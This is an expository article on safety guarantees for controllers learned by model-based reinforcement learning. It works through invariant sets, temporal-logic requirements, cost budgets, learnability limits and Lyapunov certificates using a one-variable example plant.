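# Model-based reinforcement learning under safety requirements: what can be guaranteed about learned controllers

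## Feedback control, reinforcement learning and learned models

Model-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for designing controllers from data. An algorithm records how a physical system responds to its inputs, fits a mathematical model to the recordings, and then searches for a decision rule that does well in the model. *Model-based reinforcement learning for predictive control and optimisation* (Airaldi, 2026) tests such methods in simulation on a drone, the climate of a lettuce greenhouse, and the inflow of cars at a motorway ramp.

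Control engineering is the older discipline with the same aim. Engineers usually start with an existing model, often from physics, and a list of requirements, which are properties the finished system must have rather than a score to maximize. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) say, roughly, that control theory has traditionally used a given model to provide guarantees under known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning has relied on data and adapted easily to new settings but lacked formal guarantees. Much recent work tries to combine this adaptability with formal guarantees.

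### Plant, policy and closed loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state, x, is a list of numbers containing all the information about the past that affects the future. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define it more precisely in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* as a smallest set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines the system's future behaviour. The choice of variables depends on the purpose. Position, orientation and speed may be enough for navigating a car through a town, but a racing team would also include variables for the tyres and suspension.

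The input, u, is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor torque or a valve opening. (The letter comes from the Russian *upravlenie*, control, as Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, notes; papers on reinforcement learning often write a, for action.) Everything else that pushes the state around, a gust of wind for instance, goes into the disturbance, w. If time runs in steps, the plant obeys

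x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

where the function f, the dynamics, gives the next state that would follow if nothing disturbed the system.

A policy is a rule that maps the current state to an input, u(t) = π(x(t)). Control engineers call it a "controller" or "control law". The plant and policy together form a closed loop, because the state resulting from each step is fed back to the policy at the next. In open-loop control, the whole sequence of inputs is fixed in advance. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot crossing a grid towards a goal. In still air, a fixed list of moves and a policy produce the same path. If wind blows the robot off course, following the fixed list makes it miss the goal, whereas the policy specifies a move for every cell, including the one the robot was blown into.

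A policy of this kind needs the state, but sensors often measure only part of it. Inferring the rest is called state estimation, a separate subject. Brunke and colleagues set it aside by assuming direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the state.

### A plant with a single state variable

The following plant is about as small as a plant can be and still go wrong:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1.

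The disturbance is zero for now, and the target is x = 0. With no input, the state moves 20% further from zero at every step, much as an upright pendulum falls faster the further it leans. The controller therefore has to push the state back towards zero, but the size of its input is limited.

For positive x, the strongest correction is u = −1, so the smallest next state that any controller can reach is 1.2x − 1. This differs from 5 by 1.2(x − 5), so if the state is above 5, its excess over 5 grows by a fifth at each step even under full correction. At exactly 5, full correction holds the state where it is, and below 5 it brings the state down. The same argument with the signs reversed applies below −5. Because of the limits of the plant and its actuator, no controller can bring the state back once |x| exceeds 5, however well designed it is or however much data went into it.

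A disturbance can push the state across that line. From x = 4.9, full correction brings the state to 4.88, which is still recoverable, but a disturbance of 0.2 in the same step brings it to 5.08 instead.

Here is a policy for this plant:

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The formula above describes a complete neural network, which is a function built from small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights and constants a little at a time to improve the network's output by some measure. This network has two neurons, ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x − 1), and an output that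 combines them with weights −1 and +1 and a constant of 1.

Below x = −1, both neurons output zero and u = 1. Between −1 and 1, only the first neuron is active, and u = 1 − (x + 1) = −x. Above 1, both are active, and u = 1 − (x + 1) + (x − 1) = −1. The network therefore computes −x clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so its correction is proportional to the error until it reaches the maximum size of 1.

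Two runs of the closed loop, one from x = 3 and one from x = 5.5, go as follows.

| Step | State from x = 3 | Input | State from x = 5.5 | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | −1.000 | 5.500 | −1.000 |
| 1 | 2.600 | −1.000 | 5.600 | −1.000 |
| 2 | 2.120 | −1.000 | 5.720 | −1.000 |
| 3 | 1.544 | −1.000 | 5.864 | −1.000 |
| 4 | 0.853 | −0.853 | 6.037 | −1.000 |
| 5 | 0.171 | −0.171 | 6.244 | −1.000 |
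| 6 | 0.034 | −0.034 | 6.493 | −1.000 |

Once the state is within 1 of the target, the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.2x(t), so the error shrinks by a factor of five per step. Starting from 5.5, the policy applies the right input at every step but still fails to bring the state to the target.

### Reward, return and trial and error

The policy above was designed by a person who knew the coefficient 1.2. Reinforcement learning is used when nobody knows the dynamics well enough to design a policy by hand, or when the best policy is too complicated to write down. The designer supplies a reward, a number r(t) that scores each step, and the algorithm looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards over a run. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the return is r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + ….

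For the small plant, a natural reward is −x², which is highest at the target. Without discounting, the run from x = 3 has a return of about −23.4, most of it from the first three states. Control engineers tend to minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, but Brunke and colleagues point out that the two problems are the same apart from the sign. Because disturbances and starting states vary, the algorithm maximises the expected return, which is an average over many possible runs.

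Model-free methods do this by trial and error on the plant itself, with no attempt to predict what it will do. Q-learning, one of the best known, keeps an estimate Q(x, u) of the return that follows from applying input u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each real step, from x to a new state x′ with reward r, it nudges the estimate:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α(r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u))

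The maximum is over the inputs u′ available in the new state, and α is a small step size. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. Policy-gradient methods, another large group, adjust the policy directly by making inputs more probable when good returns followed them.

Either way, the algorithm has to try inputs whose effects are not yet known. According to Airaldi, learning a satisfactory policy often takes millions of interaction steps. In a computer game these steps only use electricity, but on hardware they take time and may do damage. In the small plant, for example, three steps with u = 0 from x = 3 take the state to 5.18, from which it cannot recover.

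### The model-based loop

Model-based methods start by running some policy on the plant and recording the transitions (state, input, next state). They then fit a model that predicts the next state from the state and the input, use the model to find a better policy, and run that policy on the plant to collect more data. Repeating these steps matters because a better policy tends to visit different states from those in the first batch, and the model must be fitted to data from those states too.

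Suppose the engineer of the small plant knows that the input adds directly to the next state but does not know the coefficient a in the model x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t). Brunke and colleagues set up the general problem in the same way, with a part known beforehand and a part to learn. The first recorded transition starts at x = 1 with u = 0. With a disturbance of −0.05, the next state is 1.15, so the best fit is a = 1.15. The next two transitions go from x = 2 to 1.42 and from x = 4 to 3.77, both with u = −1 and a slight disturbance. The least-squares fit, which is the value of a with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors over all three transitions, is then 1.194. Real models have thousands of parameters or more, but fitting them often means minimising the same kind of sum.

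There are two common ways to use the model to improve control. One is model predictive control, which makes a new plan at every step. The controller measures the state, uses the model to predict the results of various input sequences over the next N steps, and picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost among those that respect the limits on input and state. It applies only the first input, then measures the state again and replans. From x = 3 with N = 3, the best plan for the small plant is −1, −1, −1, with predicted states 2.6, 2.12 and 1.544. If a disturbance puts the plant at 2.7 after the first step, the next plan starts from 2.7. Replanning from each new measurement provides feedback, even though each plan on its own is open-loop.

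Model predictive control is much older than its use with learned models. Gammelli and colleagues trace it to the process industries of the 1970s, especially chemical engineering, where temperature limits mattered and processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to solve the optimisation between control steps. Robots now solve it tens or hundreds of times a second. The optimisation is well understood when the model is simple, such as a linear model with a quadratic cost. With a general nonlinear model, planners often use sampling instead. The crudest version, random shooting, draws many input sequences at random, runs each through the model and keeps the best.

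The other way is to train a policy on simulated experience. A run of the policy inside the model is called a rollout. Rollouts are easy to generate, so the algorithm can produce as many as it needs and apply a model-free method to them. The classic example is Dyna-Q, which is based on Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of the early 1990s. After every real step, it performs one Q-learning update with the real transition, updates the model, and then performs n more Q-learning updates with transitions that the model generates. Janner describes a later relative, model-based policy optimisation, which starts rollouts from states the plant has visited and keeps them short because small prediction errors compound. On simulated control benchmarks, it matched the final performance of the best model-free methods of the time, often with a tenth of the data.

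The choice between a planner and a trained policy affects what has to run on the machine. A planner needs the model on board because it solves an optimisation problem at every step. A trained policy is a fixed function from states to inputs, and the hard computation is done at the design stage. Evaluating the two-neuron network, for example, takes a few additions and multiplications.

### Networks, ensembles and Gaussian processes

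The model and policy of the small plant each fit on one line, but those of a drone or a legged robot do not, so a general-purpose function has to take their place. A table of values would need one entry for each combination of state values, which comes to a trillion entries for six state variables at a hundred levels each. Airaldi notes that modern reinforcement learning almost always relies on function approximation for this reason, and that deep (many-layered) neural networks have replaced the linear formulas of earlier work. These networks can represent very complicated relations, require little prior knowledge of the plant, and can be trained in much the same way for different problems. A network used as a model takes the state and input and returns a predicted next state, while one used as a policy takes the state and returns an input.

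A single network's prediction comes with no indication of how far to trust it. One remedy is to train an ensemble of several networks, perhaps three to five, on the same task from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and often differ where data are scarce, so the spread gives a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could reduce. Gammelli and colleagues describe a planner that accounts for this uncertainty by drawing several plausible models, computing the return of each candidate plan under every model, and picking the plan with the best average.

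A Gaussian process represents uncertainty more directly, as a probability distribution over whole functions. The user first specifies how strongly the function's values at two points should resemble each other, given the distance between the points. Conditioning on the data then gives a best guess and a standard deviation at any new point. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows away from them. This works very well with little data, but the computation time of the exact method grows with the cube of the number of data points, so neural networks are used instead for large data sets.

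A network policy that the loop has trained to a high expected return in the learned model may still fail on the plant. The average can be high even if a few runs end badly, and the model differs from the plant. In the model with a = 1.15, the first fit from above, the point of no return lies at 6.67 instead of 5. Starting from 5.5, the two-neuron policy brings the simulated state to within 0.01 of zero in fourteen steps, but over the same steps the plant's state grows to 11.4. Airaldi finds that standard reinforcement learning offers few guarantees that the finished policy will respect constraints, and none for the learning phase.

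## What a safety requirement is, and how it differs from a reward

An engineer who has to approve a machine needs someone to show that the closed loop meets every requirement, and a good average return does not show this. "Requirement-based control" is a convenient description of designing and judging controllers this way, rather than the name of a school. Much of classical control engineering would fit the description.

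A closed loop either meets a requirement or fails it, whereas a return is a score with no threshold for passing. The two-neuron policy has a return of about −23.4 from x = 3, and another policy might have a return of −25, but we cannot tell from these returns whether either policy let the state cross a limit.

### Limits, stability and tolerance

The simplest safety requirement is a limit that holds at all times. Brunke and colleagues write it as c(x(t), u(t), w(t)) ≤ 0 for every t, where the function c measures how far the system is over the limit. For the small plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the limit on the input becomes |u| − 1 ≤ 0, and the two-neuron policy meets it in every state because it clips its output at ±1. Suppose the plant must also keep |x| ≤ 4. From x = 4 the policy brings the state to 3.8, and from any smaller positive x the next state is below 3.8. The same holds with the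 signs reversed, so a run that starts within the limit never leaves it. Engineers call such a set of states an invariant set. A disturbance of up to 0.2 keeps the state within the limit, since 3.8 + 0.2 is exactly 4, but a disturbance of 0.3 can push it out.

Here, checking a single step was enough to establish safety for all time, which no number of simulated runs could do. Lyapunov and barrier functions extend the same argument to plants whose invariant sets are harder to identify.

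A target is stable if every run that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if those runs also converge to it. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, gives a stricter definition that also sets a rate of convergence, |x(t)| ≤ m·e^(−αt)·|x(0)| for some positive m and α. The small closed loop meets this bound within 1 of the target, because the error shrinks to a fifth at each step. If the bound holds from every starting state, the stability is global. No controller can make the small plant globally stable, because none can bring the state back from beyond 5. An engineer can instead require a large enough region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the loop converges. For the two-neuron policy, this region is everything strictly between −5 and 5.

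Limits and stability are independent requirements. El Mabsout gives the example of an oven that must stay below 400°F and settle at 200°F. An oven that overshoots to 450°F before settling is stable but exceeds the limit, while one that is never switched on stays below the limit but never reaches 200°F.

The arithmetic so far assumed that the coefficient is exactly 1.2. Under a tolerance requirement, the property must hold for every dynamics f in a stated set and every disturbance w in a stated range. Suppose the engineer knows only that the coefficient lies between 1.15 and 1.25 and that |w| ≤ 0.1. In the worst case, the next state from x > 1 is 1.25x − 1 + 0.1, which is smaller than x only for x below 3.6. The limit |x| ≤ 4 now fails, because the state can go from 4 to 4.1, but a limit of 3.5 holds. The state also cannot be guaranteed to converge to exactly zero if a disturbance can arrive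 at every step. The policy does bring the state from anywhere within 3.5 to within 0.14 of zero and keep it there, so the engineer would have to rewrite the stability requirement in those terms. The controller is unchanged, but the guarantee covers a smaller range of states because it now covers more plants.

### Deadlines and logic

Many requirements involve time and order, such as "get within 0.1 of the target in six steps and never exceed 4 on the way". Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. Its best-known form, linear temporal logic (LTL), combines propositions about the current state using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators for time. G p means that p holds now and at every later step, F p means that p holds now or at some later step, and X p means that p holds at the next step. p U q means that q holds now or at some later step, and that p holds at every step before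 then.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write some classic control exercises in this notation. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to a hilltop is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up. The order of the operators matters, since a pendulum that swings through the upright position forever without stopping there satisfies G F up but not F G up. Longer formulas combine these pieces to express tasks like the one in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), where a robot must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

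Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. Its propositions compare a function of the state with a threshold, and its operators have time intervals. El Mabsout writes one of the oven's requirements as G(x > 400 → F[0,1] G[0,10] (x < 400)). This means that whenever the oven exceeds 400°F, it must drop below that temperature within one second and stay below it for ten seconds.

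An STL formula also comes with a number, its robustness, for how well a run satisfies it. For the proposition |x| < 200, the robustness is 200 − |x|. For G one takes the smallest value over the interval, for F the largest, and for "and" the smaller of the two values. A positive result means that the run meets the requirement, a negative one that it does not. These are the values for the two-neuron policy's run from x = 3, whose last two states are 0.171 at step 5 and 0.034 at step 6:

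| Requirement | Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within 4 of the target | G[0,6] (−4 < x < 4) | 1.000 |
| Get within 0.1 of it by step 6 | F[0,6] (−0.1 < x < 0.1) | 0.066 |
| Get within 0.1 of it by step 5 | F[0,5] (−0.1 < x < 0.1) | −0.071 |
| Stay within 4 and get within 0.1 by step 6 | both formulas joined by "and" | 0.066 |

Robustness is useful to a learning algorithm because it measures how close a failed run came to meeting the requirement, and El Mabsout mentions differentiable versions that gradient methods can optimise. But robustness is calculated for a single run, while the requirement covers all runs. A policy trained to maximise average robustness can therefore offset a violation in one run with large margins in ninety-nine others.

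### A budget for expected cost

Work on safe reinforcement learning often uses a different kind of constraint. A Markov decision process is the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost signal c, separate from the reward, and a budget d. The problem is then to

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(t)] ≤ d,

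where E is the average over runs. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, adopt it for plants with unknown dynamics because it is flexible and covers several other definitions of safety. They also see a benefit in keeping cost out of the reward, since a policy then cannot make up for harm by scoring more points.

A constraint on expected cost limits only the average, so it can permit crashes. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, with no discounting. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, and a budget of d = 0.05 permits crashes in up to 5% of episodes. Discounting loosens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the discounted cost, so a policy that crashes only at that step can crash in more than 13% of episodes and stay within the budget.

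The average usually covers starting states as well. Suppose the small plant starts anywhere between −5.2 and 5.2 with equal probability, and a run counts as 1 if it never returns to the target and 0 otherwise. The two-neuron policy fails from every start beyond ±5, which is 3.8% of them, so its average stays within the limit of 0.05 even though it fails every time from x = 5.1.

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. At the strictest level, the constraint holds at all times. At the middle level, it holds with at least a stated probability. At the loosest level, where they place limits on expected total cost, the method only encourages the controller to satisfy the constraint. Their formula for the middle level applies to each time step separately, so the probability of satisfying the constraint over a whole run can be much lower. If the chance of staying within a limit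 is 99% at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of staying within it for 100 steps is only 37%.

If costs are never negative, a budget of zero is in principle as strict as a hard limit, because an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. Some theorems about constrained processes don't apply to a zero budget, though. Wendl and colleagues, for example, assume that the optimal policy's expected cost is strictly below the budget d, which is impossible when d = 0. A budget for the expected total works well for gearbox wear or battery use, which add up over many runs and where the designer cares about the average, but it is much less suitable for collisions.

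### Penalties in the reward

An optimal policy may still break a safety requirement if the designer, for simplicity, replaces the constraint with a penalty subtracted from the reward for each violation. Consider a delivery robot that can take a shortcut. The shortcut earns 1 more than the normal route but leads to a crash with probability 0.01, and each crash carries a penalty of 50. The shortcut's expected advantage is 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so the optimal policy takes it and crashes about once in a hundred trips. The optimisation worked correctly, but the designer wanted no crashes and specified a reward that allows them when the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

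A penalty above 100 would make this shortcut not worth taking, but the designer usually has to choose the penalty before anyone knows the crash probability. The threshold is the gain divided by that probability, so if the probability were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. For any finite penalty, there is a risk small enough to be worth taking. An enormous penalty can also make standing still the best policy, if every way of moving carries some risk. Increasing the penalty doesn't help an algorithm that has yet to see a crash, either. There is a 37% chance that 100 trial runs of the shortcut include no crash, and the data then make it look free of risk.

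A more refined approach lets the algorithm tune the penalty, so the designer does not have to guess it. The algorithm maximises the return minus λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds d, raising the multiplier λ while the measured cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. Suppose a crash counts as a cost of 1 and d = 0.005. The best policy always takes the shortcut when λ is below 100, crashing in 1% of trips, which is twice the limit, and never takes it when λ is above 100. Tuning therefore moves λ towards 100, and the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut at random on half of its trips. The result is still a limit on expected cost, with all the weaknesses of an average, and the policy may exceed even that limit while λ is still rising.

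Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot, in general, choose a discounted reward whose optimal policies are the ones most likely to meet a requirement, even one as simple as "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay safe". In their setting, the states and actions are finite and known but the transition probabilities are unknown, so the designer has to choose the reward and discount factor without them. For some layouts of states and actions, whatever the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities under which a policy with the highest return does not have the highest chance of meeting the requirement. This is true even if the reward can depend on the whole history of the run.

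Discounting can make a reward favor a controller that is less likely to meet the requirement. Suppose γ = 0.99, the requirement is to reach the goal, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. A fast route gets there in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a dead end, while a slow route always gets there but takes 1,000 steps on average. The slow route is certain to meet the requirement, yet its discounted value is only about 0.09, against 0.89 for the fast one. Moving γ close enough to 1 fixes this example, but for any γ below 1, the same problem occurs with a slow enough route.

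Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average per step removes the fading, and Alur and colleagues show that averages can express both requirements if the reward has a little memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to every LTL formula. The paper's example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once shows why the reward needs memory. One visit has no effect on the average over an infinite run, so under a reward without memory, a policy that never visits the station scores as high as one that visits once. A reward that depends on the number of visits so far can give the two policies different scores. Some rewards can therefore express requirements, but the discounted rewards used in most practical algorithms often cannot, at least when the designer does not know the transition probabilities.

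### Learning a requirement from data alone

Even when the requirement is stated perfectly, an algorithm still has to learn a policy that meets it. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every finite environment, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

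Yang and colleagues proved that this is possible for an LTL formula if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Stay upright for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "always stay upright" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

The idea of the proof fits in a room with two buttons. Most presses do nothing. One button opens the way to the goal with probability p at each press, and the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Both outcomes are permanent. In a mirror-image room the buttons are swapped. Until a press has some effect, the data from the two rooms are identical and the algorithm can only guess, so in at least one room it picks a good policy no more than half the time. With probability (1 − p)^N, nothing happens in N presses, which leads to the bound

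N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the algorithm needs at least 161 samples if p = 0.01, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Nobody knows p in advance, so no number of samples fixed beforehand is guaranteed to be enough. The result holds even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state, and it also applies to "never fall through the trapdoor". Alur and colleagues reached the same conclusion for safety requirements at about the same time. They showed that any bound on the number of poor policies, polynomial or not, must depend on the transition probabilities.

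Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on an environment of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell.

The theorem concerns near-optimal policies, requirements over unlimited time, and environments where the designer knows only the states and actions, so how much it matters for a real controller depends on how well these premises fit. Strictly speaking, a machine that runs for a million steps has a finitary requirement. If p is far below one in a million, neither button is likely to do anything in that time, and a wrong guess does little harm. The number of samples needed can still be enormous, but it is finite and known beforehand.

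Extra knowledge about the environment helps too, and PAC algorithms exist if the designer knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a different quantity, roughly the time a run needs to show its long-term behaviour, and gives a sample bound polynomial in that time.

Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still succeed in the limit. Le and colleagues first proved this for LTL in general. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, then built an algorithm that guesses the smallest transition probability and halves both its guess and its error tolerance at every stage. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies. How long this takes depends on the unknown probabilities, so an engineer cannot tell whether the algorithm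 has reached that point.

### Where the requirement enters the design

In classical design, the engineer starts with a model of the system, adds a bound on what the model leaves out, and derives a controller that provably meets the requirement. In robust control, as Brunke and colleagues describe it, the bound covers disturbances and unknown dynamics, and a single fixed controller has to stabilise every system within that bound. Adaptive control instead adjusts the controller's parameters during operation, but the engineer must know in advance what form the unknown part takes. Model predictive control imposes the requirements as limits on each plan. A common robust version, tube-based control, tightens those limits and uses a second controller to keep the true state within a known distance of the plan.

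In model-based reinforcement learning, designers usually start with the data and the reward. They can then add the safety requirement as a penalty, a cost budget, a constraint on a planner that uses the learned model, or a test of the finished policy. A penalty or budget influences what the algorithm learns, but as the shortcut showed, the resulting policy may not meet the original requirement. A final test can establish that it does, but if the policy fails, it has to be retrained.

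Both routes need a model to provide a guarantee. El Mabsout makes this point about PID controllers, a very common type that computes its control input from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A PID controller runs without a model, but proving that it reaches its target requires a model that is accurate enough. Wendl and colleagues likewise begin with a cautious policy that must stay within the cost budget under every model consistent with their prior knowledge, much as robust control requires stability for every plant within its bound.

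Alur and colleagues give an extreme example of the danger of choosing a policy to suit only one model. In the true system, one action keeps the state safe forever and another is certain to fail. In the model, every probability is off by at most a tiny amount. The safe action therefore carries a slight risk at each step, which adds up to certain failure over unlimited time, while the other action has a small chance of lasting safety. The optimal policy for the model therefore takes the action that always fails in the true system.

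Control engineers met a similar problem in 1978 in one of their best-understood methods, so it is not peculiar to infinite time and logical formulas. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator is the optimal controller for a plant with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. It estimates the state from noisy measurements and multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. Engineers already knew that the version with exact measurements of every state variable stays stable even if the actuator is half as strong as in the model, or many times stronger. In "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators", John Doyle showed that no such guarantee exists when the controller relies on estimates.

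His example has two state variables, whose rates of change are

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w.

The controller measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1, while the disturbance w has intensity σ. The cost is the total of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² over time. The optimal controller sets u to −f times the sum of its estimates of x₁ and x₂, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). It corrects each estimate by g times the difference between the measured and estimated x₁, with g = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the model is exact, the closed loop is stable.

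If the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, the growth rates of the closed loop are the roots of a degree-four polynomial whose constant term is 1 + (1 − m)fg. When m exceeds 1 + 1/(fg), this term is negative, so one root is positive and the state grows exponentially. For q = σ = 60, both f and g equal 10, so an actuator slightly more than 1% too strong makes the closed loop unstable. With q and σ near 10,000, the margin is about 0.01%, and it approaches zero as they increase. Each of these controllers is optimal for its model, but the cost function did not include tolerance to model error, so optimising it did not ensure that tolerance. Robust control, which developed in the following years, made it a separate requirement.

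## What a guarantee says and what it assumes

An LQG regulator can be stable for its model and unstable for a plant that differs from the model by 1%. Calling a controller "stable" therefore means little until someone adds for which plants, from which starting states and for how long. Written out in full, a guarantee for a learned controller has roughly this form:

*For every starting state in a set S, every dynamics f in the plausible-model set F, every disturbance within a stated range and every time t from 0 to T, the closed loop meets the requirement. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, this whole statement is true.*

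The plausible-model set contains all dynamics consistent with both the data and the engineer's prior assumptions. The small plant, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with u between −1 and 1, has a guarantee of this kind. If a lies between 1.15 and 1.25 and |w| never exceeds 0.1, then under the two-neuron policy every run that starts within 3.5 of the target stays within 3.5 of it forever. Here S is the set of states with |x| ≤ 3.5, F has one member for each value of a in that range, and T is infinite.

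### Changing one part at a time

The probability 1 − δ applies to the data set used to compute the range, not to individual runs. Suppose the range from 1.15 to 1.25 comes from a statistical method that captures the true coefficient for 95% of data sets, so δ = 0.05. If the range contains the true coefficient, every run stays within the limit, rather than 19 in 20. If it does not, no run is guaranteed to, and a manufacturer that has installed the controller in a thousand identical machines has no guarantee for any of them.

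A guarantee over a finite horizon can be true even when a later failure is already inevitable. With a = 1.2, no disturbance and a start at x = 5.01, the excess over 5 grows by a fifth at each step, even under full correction. The state first passes 6 at the 26th step, so a guarantee that |x| stays below 6 for 25 steps would be true, even though the state was beyond recovery from the start.

How much a per-step risk grows over a run depends on how the steps are related. If each step has a 1% risk of violating the limit, the risk of at least one violation in 500 steps is about 99.3% when the steps are independent, but only 1% when the same 1% of runs violate the limit at every step. To keep the risk per run at or below 1% however the steps are related, an engineer can divide the 1% by 500 and require a risk of at most 0.002% at each step.

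The algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws many possible dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts only policies that meet a cost budget, with a margin, under all of them. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode and under the final policy. This probability covers all the training episodes together, so the risk does not build up as training goes on. A guarantee for the final policy alone would not limit crashes during training. But the budget limits only the average cost over episodes of a fixed length, and the paper leaves limits on every state to future work.

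The order of the parts also matters, because a guarantee needs one policy that works for every model in F, which is more than a suitable policy for each model. Suppose the input of the small plant has an unknown strength b, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t), and ignore the limit on u. For any nonzero b, some gain k makes the rule u = kx stabilise the plant. If b = 1, k has to lie between −2.2 and −0.2. If b = 11, it has to lie between −0.2 and about −0.018. These ranges do not overlap, so no single k works for both. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026), in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization*, show that a linear controller with memory, which also uses earlier states, can stabilise such pairs even when one input is more than 11 times as strong as the other. They do not establish how much memory the controller needs.

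A single controller often has requirements at more than one of the three safety levels that Brunke and colleagues distinguish. Input limits are typically hard, meaning they must never be violated, while state limits may be soft.

A guarantee's level sets only how strictly the requirement applies, and the range of plants the guarantee covers can matter more. For a = 1.2, the two-neuron policy has a hard guarantee that a run from x = 4.5 stays within 4.5 of the target. If a is actually 1.25, the guarantee fails, because the state grows to 4.625 in one step even under full correction.

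### From one step to all time

No test can last forever, so a guarantee with an infinite horizon has to come from a proof. For an invariant set, such as the states within 4 of the target, the proof only needs to show that one step from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. When F contains several models or a disturbance acts on the plant, this must hold for every model and every allowed disturbance.

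An invariant set shows that the state stays within the set, but not that it reaches the target. To show that it does, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, a continuous function that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Suppose the closed loop is continuous and V decreases in one step from every state except the target in a bounded region of the form V ≤ c. Then every run that starts in that region converges to the target. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) compares the decrease in V to going downhill and suggests the energy of a mechanical system as a good candidate for V.

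For the small plant with a = 1.2 and no disturbance, V(x) = |x| is enough to prove convergence. Between −1 and 1, the two-neuron policy gives x(t+1) = 0.2x(t), so V shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. For x between 1 and 5, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is positive, and it is smaller than x because 0.2x is less than 1. The same holds for x between −5 and −1 with the signs reversed. V therefore decreases from every state with 0 < |x| < 5, and every run that starts there converges to zero. Runs that start near the edge converge slowly, and one from 4.99 takes 33 steps to get below 1.

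The proof would fail without continuity. For example, a closed loop could move the state from x to (x + 1)/2 if x is above 1, and to 0 if x is between 0 and 1. V would decrease at every step, but a run from x = 2 would pass through 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 and approach 1 instead of 0.

A barrier function B proves that a system stays within its limits. In a simple version, B ≤ 0 in every permitted starting state, B > 0 in every forbidden state, and any state with B ≤ 0 leads to a next state with B ≤ 0. The states with B ≤ 0 then form an invariant set that contains no forbidden state. For a limit of 4 on |x|, B(x) = |x| − 4 works, since the policy brings every state within 4 of the target to within 3.8 of it. Lyapunov and barrier functions are both certificates, functions whose one-step condition proves a property for all time. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa,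 Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) includes both among the tools for making learned controllers safe.

If the engineer knows only that a lies between 1.15 and 1.25, V must decrease for every value of a in that range. In the worst case, the next state from x > 1 is 1.25x − 1, which is smaller than x only when x < 4. The guaranteed region therefore shrinks from |x| < 5 to |x| < 4. A better policy would not enlarge it, because at a = 1.25 even full correction only holds the state at 4. If a is really 1.2, the policy still brings the state back from 4.5, but the engineer cannot prove this without more data.

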